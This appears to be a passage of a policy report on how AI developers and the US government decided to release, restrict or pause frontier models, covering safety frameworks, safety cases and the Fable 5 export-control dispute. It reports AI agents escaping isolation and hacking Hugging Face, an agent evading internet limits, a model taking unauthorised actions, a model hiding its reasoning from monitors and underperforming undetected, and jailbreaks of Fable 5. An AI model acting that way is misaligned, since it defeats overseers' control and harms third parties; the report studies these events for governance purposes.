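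Medicine's slow way of reaching agreement may also suit AI poorly. Bommasani wants AI researchers to build scientific consensus through a process based on that of the UN's climate panel, which publishes its main reports about every five years. The panel's careful wording about uncertainty would be useful in AI, but its timetable would be too slow, since several generations of models would be released and replaced between reports.

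Safety engineering may be a better guide than GRADE to rare disasters, because it deals better with harms that have not happened yet. Without waiting for randomised trials, engineers list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely and serious each failure is, and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to adapt such methods from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI.

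But engineers can test thousands of identical valves to learn how often one sticks, and an AI model, unlike a valve, might look for a way around the safety system. AI developers have no comparable failure rates, so they would still have to base their estimates on benchmarks, red-teaming and trials. Someone would then have to judge how far to trust each result. The medical questions about bias, precision and indirectness still help with that judgment, even where the medical ratings don't.

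## How AI developers decide to release, restrict or pause

An AI developer usually decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to release, relying mostly on its own tests. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI acted on very different amounts of evidence when they added safeguards, held models back or stopped training.

| What prompted the decision | Decision | What outsiders could check |
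|---|---|---|
| Danger not ruled out | Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The safeguards, but not the model's abilities without them |
| Danger not ruled out | OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent "High" for biology, July 2025 | The same |
| Danger not ruled out, then confirmed | OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | No scores in August, OpenAI's own results in September |
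| Failed tests | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Almost nothing |
| A real incident | OpenAI pauses training, July and August 2026 | The incident, but not the pause |
| No particular incident | Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Little beyond the announcement |

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. In the company's own small trial of planning tasks, people using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

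It therefore added filters that block a narrow range of requests about such weapons, and it protected the model's weights better against theft. It also said it might relax these measures if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In June 2025 OpenAI set out how it would strengthen its safeguards as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On 17 July the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

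Both companies released their models with the safeguards already in place. Anyone with an account could try to get past the filters, but only the companies and the testers they invited could measure what the models would do with the filters off. The decision was based on those measurements. The later laboratory trial with novices, which used models from the same period, did not settle whether the danger was real.

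### What "cannot rule out" leaves undecided

The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on whoever says a model is harmless. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer adds the safeguards. This makes sense when the safeguards' drawbacks are small compared with the harm they might prevent, but the standard does not determine whether the developer should release the model.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model could help someone build a weapon. On an invented scale, releasing it without safeguards would do 100 units of harm if the danger is real. Withholding it would lose 7 units of useful work, and releasing it with safeguards would lose 2 because they block some harmless requests. The table shows the expected loss from each option.

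| Option | Safeguards prevent 90% of the harm | Safeguards prevent 40% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| Release with safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| Withhold | 7 | 7 |

In both columns, using safeguards is better than using none, and the more effective safeguards would be worth adding even if the chance of danger were only about 2%. The evidence about the model's abilities is the same in both columns, but the developer should release the model in the first and withhold it in the second. The release decision depends on how well the safeguards work, and the developer needs separate evidence for that.

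The standard is also vague about probability. Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so a company has to decide in advance which test results would be reassuring enough. As models outperform experts on more biology tests, fewer reassuring results remain possible. The standard may soon apply to every new frontier model, and it would then not help companies decide which ones need more than the usual safeguards.

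### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same standard for hacking in August 2026. A model reaches its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI tested its unreleased model Astra over a few days in early August. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and it announced this the next day.

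OpenAI paused only those internal activities on Astra that did not meet new security rules, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act by itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed "a little longer" before a general release, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

The August announcement would have failed most of the conditions for relying on an unpublished report. It contained no scores, named no outside reader and gave no date for the full results. These omissions mattered less than usual because OpenAI was restricting only itself and could easily reverse the measures.

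On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Its report *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the protections of a browser and an operating system.

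This is much more direct evidence than a biology quiz, because the model performed the dangerous task itself and could not have found unknown flaws from memory. But the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described only a few, so someone still had to judge that the results would extend to others.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give other defenders access later.

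The case for releasing a model at the Critical level depended on its safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how much lower.

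The company also tested whether the model would attack systems it had no permission to access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards off, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests were run, since zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, gives a further reason for caution. Developers look for bad behaviour partly by monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. OpenAI found that Astra controlled this reasoning better than its predecessor and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI pointed out that Astra did this under instruction and that its other tests showed a better-behaved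 model. But those results are less convincing if the model can hide what it is doing.

Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI had promised in August to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing. Its two September summaries mention external attempts to break the safeguards but don't name any outside tester, and they refer readers to the system card for details.

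### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things its user had not permitted.

A failed test is a clearer reason to hold a model back than an inconclusive one. OpenAI had observed the problem, so it no longer had to estimate whether the danger existed. Users also lost fairly little by waiting, because they could already use GPT-6 Astra, and delaying an upgrade does much less harm than delaying a product with no substitute.

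Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but wanted more information. Fazl Barez of Oxford University said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, and he called for independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

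Barez also warned against training a model to do better on the tests it had failed, which may leave the underlying fault in place. Repeated testing also gives an unsafe model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a set of tests. If the company adjusts and retests it, up to ten tests in all, the chance that an unsafe version passes at least once is about 40%. A developer whose model has failed a test should therefore reserve some new tests for the final version, ideally held by an outside group that has not shown them to the people training the model.

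It is unclear how quickly OpenAI acted, since it appears not to have published the date of the failed tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's general account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. The models, which had not been told to target Hugging Face, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

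The dates of the attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, and the later ones from the company's announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| Immediately afterwards | OpenAI pauses research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
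| During the following weeks | It stops some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 18 August | It announces the training pause and says its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the largest run |

OpenAI did not need a high threshold of evidence for the first pause, because its agents had already done real damage, the same weaknesses might have let others do more, and the company could narrow the pause quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. A significant amount of work was still on hold in mid-August.

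The slowest step was noticing the problem. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were behind the attack until a week after it ended, and by then the victim had already disclosed it. A company cannot apply a rule about when to pause if it does not know what its models are doing.

The company responded with much more monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Under the new rules, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This sets the burden of proof in advance, so staff do not have to show that something dangerous is happening before they pause. The deadline also prevents a long argument while the work continues.

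The decision to restart was harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI said in August that it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend, before it resumed the largest run. It restarted the run ten days later, saying that it had put new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not specify any test results that the run had needed to achieve. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had published reports on the incident two days before the restart, so outsiders could learn a lot about what had gone wrong but little about why it was safe to continue.

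OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That may be true, and it is reassuring about customers' use of the models. But the agents were running in a test with reduced safeguards, so the claim is irrelevant to the next test of that kind.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes another pause that summer, during limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

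According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. Within five days, the company had announced another pause, covering other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. By November, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access. A specific fix like this is usually better than a long pause because it deals with the known weakness and lets other work continue.

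### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, though no particular incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

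Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model more advanced than its predecessors. During that period, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Two weeks is long enough for automated tests and some red-teaming, but far too short for a trial with human participants.

In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. He says it had limited its own staff's use of another model while it continued testing. Anthropic took both measures in response to specific shortcomings, unlike the training delay.

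In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued more generally in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down to let safety work catch up. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier supports the claim that progress had sped up. Evidence of this trend is a reasonable basis for a short delay, because if safety work takes a fixed number of months and models improve twice as fast, the company will be further behind on safety with each release.

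The choice of six weeks is harder to explain. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. Giving up that much of the lead is a significant sacrifice, but it does not show that six weeks is long enough. Anthropic has set a date to review the decision but does not appear to have said what results would end the delay.

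Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It also reports that the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The announcement was therefore not entirely new, but the delay is more likely to be real because a false statement to investors would have carried legal risk. The post overlooks that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", and that they could confirm the dates if the company lets them publish what they see.

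Lifland (2026) objects more fundamentally, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, six weeks will make little difference to the largest dangers, but it could still be enough for Anthropic's more modest stated purpose of fixing known problems, such as weak protection against theft.

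### What the written frameworks require

Developers set capability thresholds in frameworks that are conditional promises. If a model reaches a threshold, its developer should have safeguards of a certain strength, and if it cannot provide them, it should stop developing or releasing the model.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that international safety standards instead define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but they do not specify how likely harm must be before the developer acts, or how much risk may remain after it adds safeguards.

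Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to the news site Semafor. The policy instead relies on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued. The delay in November therefore went further than the company's published rules required, but the company is free to end it at any time.

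The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. A 2025 revision replaced this limit with a less specific requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk of severe harm. The word "sufficiently" leaves the decision almost entirely to the company. Models rated High must meet the requirement before release, and models rated Critical must also meet it during development. OpenAI applied the requirement when it released Astra.

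After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. By November it had described new reviews at each stage of development, but it appears not to have published a complete new version of the framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, and had said the framework remained the foundation.

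There is also a dispute about who applies these rules inside OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Safety cases

OpenAI now wants to support its decisions with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. The developer has to argue that the system is safe, so weak evidence counts against release.

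For a frontier model, the argument usually takes one of three forms:

- **Inability.** The model cannot do the dangerous thing.
- **Control.** The model could do it, but safeguards would prevent the harm.
- **Alignment.** The model is unlikely to attempt it.

A company that says it cannot rule out a danger can no longer base its safety case on the model's inability to cause harm. In that position, Anthropic relied mainly on control for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI needed both control and alignment for Astra, because a model that can hack by itself could do harm without a malicious user. Astra's ability to hide its reasoning weakens both arguments, since monitoring is part of the control and also provides much of the evidence of alignment. A good safety case would have to address this overlap openly. Otherwise the company might count monitoring and alignment as two independent protections when a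 single fault could defeat both.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that frontier training runs of the kind the company had paused should not continue without structured safety documents. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that engineers cannot yet predict the way they can predict an aircraft's. It has since said it has introduced them.

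The value of a safety case depends on who can reject it, because one that only its authors read could become a justification for what the company already wanted to do. OpenAI says that its internal safety group "may" review decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. That wording does not require either group to approve every decision.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

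*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry, but the companies could score much higher by copying each other's existing practices. A company that adopted the best of these on every criterion would score 54%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing, and did not say clearly who would make the final decision. An outsider would therefore struggle to predict what a company will do, or to show later that it had broken a promise.

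California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the fines could discourage companies from making clear promises.

The grades measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. The grades also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, looked at companies' conduct more broadly in its July 2025 AI Safety Index. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave none of the seven companies more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. Both groups want stricter rules, but Stelling and colleagues publish the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check whether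 the grades are fair.

### Whether competition moves the thresholds

An obvious objection to voluntary thresholds is that companies will relax them when a competitor gets ahead. Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest example. Stelling and colleagues found that other commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, and that several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have released.

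Developers sometimes have good reason to take competitors into account. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does 95 units of net harm and withholding a safe one loses 5 units of benefit. Withholding is then the better choice if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If there is an 80% chance that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model anyway, withholding a dangerous model prevents only 19 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises to about 21%. But the competitor can make the same calculation. If each company's model has a 15% chance of being dangerous, and each company sees an 80% chance that the other will release, both would release, although either would withhold its model if it had no competitors.

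OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make it harder for competition to weaken safeguards, but do not prevent it, since a company can stay slightly stricter than its competitors while they all become less strict.

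Anthropic and OpenAI both call for common rules. Amodei wants Congress to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They said that OpenAI's September pause had hurt its competitive position, and that common standards would stop careful companies from losing out.

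A shared threshold needs a common measure. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. A regulator could use perplexity to decide which models to examine, but would need more direct tests to decide which ones to stop.

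Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that competition can raise standards. He says that people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice often tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic, by staying at the front, also encourages others to build powerful AI faster. Both effects can occur at once, since companies may copy a filter or a testing method that requires little sacrifice but still refuse to match a delay that would lose them their lead.

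### Whether precaution withholds useful models

Companies also face the opposite charge, that they hold back models people need. This charge is most serious in cybersecurity, because the ability that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a defender repair it. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to protect themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

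Nick Mo, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that restricting legitimate customers makes the problem worse, because criminals already use open models with similar abilities and their safeguards removed (*OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). If he is right about the open models, Astra adds little risk and the restrictions have little benefit. But he spoke before OpenAI published results showing that Astra was much better at developing attacks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. His argument holds only if open models match Astra, not just GPT-5.6 Sol.

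OpenAI gives selected defenders access to the model first and widens access later. This is better than withholding the model from everyone, because those defenders can repair some software flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool. It does less for small hospitals and charities without early access, though they benefit when a supplier repairs software they use.

Delays can also last months. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead. Customers went without the model for those four months. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what Anthropic learned or fixed during it, so the company should publish what it learned and what it fixed.

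The safeguards can interrupt harmless work after release. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. This is hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose one task in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous tasks while wrongly stopping 0.1% of harmless ones. It would stop about 100 harmless tasks for each dangerous one. That may be acceptable if a user can review the action and continue within a minute, as OpenAI says some ChatGPT users can. The burden is greater for businesses that connect to the model through their own software, because their tasks simply stop. OpenAI has promised to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and customers could judge its progress if it published how many of the stopped tasks were harmless.

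## When a government restricts an AI model already released

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government imposed this pause, unlike those that developers chose themselves, and Anthropic considered the evidence for it far too weak. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

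### From launch to return

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at finding software flaws for general release. It let selected companies use the model to repair their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released a later version, Fable 5, to the public with filters that block requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

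The times in the table come from Anthropic and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The terms of the partial restoration come from Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
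| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a company source |
| 12 June, 5.21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all customers |
| 26 June | Commerce lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter filter |

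Accounts of Amazon's role conflict. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else, and that officials then referred him to Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Politico reported that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration. Axios found that at least five other companies also called officials.

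The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday afternoon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026) cites a company source who said Anthropic had immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it. Both accounts may be true, since a company can ask for details and still decline to switch off its product in the meantime.

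### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). One of the legal powers it cited covers products that might reach foreign military intelligence services, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain what such a service would do with the models.

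Officials gave several reasons elsewhere:

- No other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, one official told Axios, and the government needed time to strengthen its own defences before anyone released a model at that level.
- A trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, as Sacks put it.
- Anthropic had responded with "recklessness" and lost officials' trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

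Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report on another source of distrust. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off that company's access when asked.

Each reason calls for a different measure. If the model's ability was the problem, fixing one jailbreak would not have made it safe to export. If the jailbreak was the problem, the order did not need to cover Mythos 5, because its users had been vetted and already had fewer restrictions to get past. If officials were worried about the partner list, they could have limited it without restricting Fable 5. The letter did not say which concern prompted the order, so Anthropic could not tell from it what evidence would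 get the order lifted.

The controls may also have been under discussion before anyone reported the jailbreak. The *Post* reports that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch, and Axios reported, according to the Miami Herald, that the administration had earlier tried to stop the release. But a company source told Axios that Anthropic had given notice of the launch several times and heard no objection. Another company source said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Different agencies may have sent different messages. If some officials already thought the model's ability justified controls, Amazon's report affected the timing of the order more than the reasons for it.

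Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

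### What the Amazon report showed

It is undisputed that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the finding, said on 12 June that the flaws were minor and already known. It also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although it had since seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

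Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her. She said the researchers had used published code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and that the process took several manual steps. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

The report was therefore direct evidence that a safeguard had failed, but only indirect evidence that the failure gave attackers something valuable. A model may recognise a known flaw from its training data, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that experts have missed for years.

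Fable 5's marginal risk is the risk it added beyond that of existing tools. In Anthropic's own comparison, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak gave users nothing on the tested tasks that they could not get elsewhere. Three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7) found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model.

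But the comparison is little help in judging harder tasks. Even Haiku could exploit these flaws, so they can't show whether the jailbreak also unlocked the abilities that had made Anthropic hold back Mythos. Anthropic says the jailbreak did not unlock them.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a better test. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, and try to exploit it using Fable 5 and the jailbreak, without knowing where the flaw was. Glasswing had been running for two months, so suitable flaws probably existed. If testers tried 20 and failed on every one, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, but the result would be far more informative than Amazon's examples. Even two or three successes would have justified a suspension.

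Nobody independent has published such a test. Anthropic says that CAISI tested its safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement would be persuasive because it belongs to the department that issued the order, but only Anthropic has reported that agreement publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. Kessler and Anthropic both rely on CAISI's work, and the public cannot check either account.

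### The case for the order on 12 June

Anthropic itself had said that a model with these abilities was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and someone had bypassed them within two days. The warning was more credible because it came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a suspension.

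Officials could not find out in one afternoon how broad the jailbreak was. The people assuring them that it was narrow worked for the company selling the model and had declined to withdraw it. A company can also restore a hosted model within hours if the alarm proves false.

The threshold formula can support a short suspension even if the danger was unlikely. If there was a 10% chance that the jailbreak exposed Mythos-level abilities, suspending Fable 5 during testing is worthwhile if a day of that exposure is more than nine times as bad as a day without the model. If the chance was 2%, a day of exposure must be more than 49 times as bad. Officials worried about attacks on banks and power grids could reasonably have judged it to be that much worse in either case.

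### The case against it

Officials should have expected a jailbreak. Anthropic had said at the launch that none of its safeguards was perfect, and every other developer's model has the same weakness. Finding a jailbreak was therefore weak evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous. If testers found a narrow jailbreak within a week in 99% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, finding one would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 11%.

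Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. Officials answered that other models lacked Mythos' abilities. That difference matters only if the jailbreak unlocked those abilities, and the report did not show that it had.

The danger over the next few days was also smaller than it looked. On 12 June few people knew the technique, so an attacker would have had to discover it independently. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It could have searched three days of conversations for anyone else using the technique, and officials could have asked to see the results.

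Many people lost a useful tool during the suspension. In an early test that Anthropic publicised, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though this is a company's best example rather than an average. Glasswing partners also lost a model they were using to repair important software. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 security experts called for a reversal.

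The order made evidence harder to collect. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but its staff also lost access because they were foreign nationals.

### Narrower measures

Officials had several options besides a full withdrawal.

| Measure | Effect on the danger | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Search stored conversations | Shows whether anyone else has used the jailbreak | Nobody |
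| Block more requests involving software security | Closes the reported route and similar ones | Some programmers and defenders, for certain tasks |
| Suspend Fable 5 for a week of joint testing | Stops public use while testers find out how far the jailbreak reaches | All Fable 5 customers |
| The order of 12 June | Stops public use and partners' use | All customers and Glasswing partners, "until further notice" |

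If Anthropic could not tighten its filters within hours, the best of these options was to suspend Fable 5 for a week and list the test results that would end the suspension. That would have given officials time to run Mowshowitz's test or a similar one. The evidence was just strong enough to justify this suspension, but far too weak to justify an open-ended order that also covered Mythos 5. Officials also had not shown that Amazon's report met the minimum conditions for acting on unpublished results.

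Anthropic also made a mistake by not taking Fable 5 down while it argued with the government. Mowshowitz thought it should have, even though he considered the government's technical case absurd. A voluntary suspension would have let Anthropic set the terms and keep access open for its partners, and it might have lasted only days. Under the order, the partners that Commerce approved waited two weeks to regain access, and the public waited almost 19 days.

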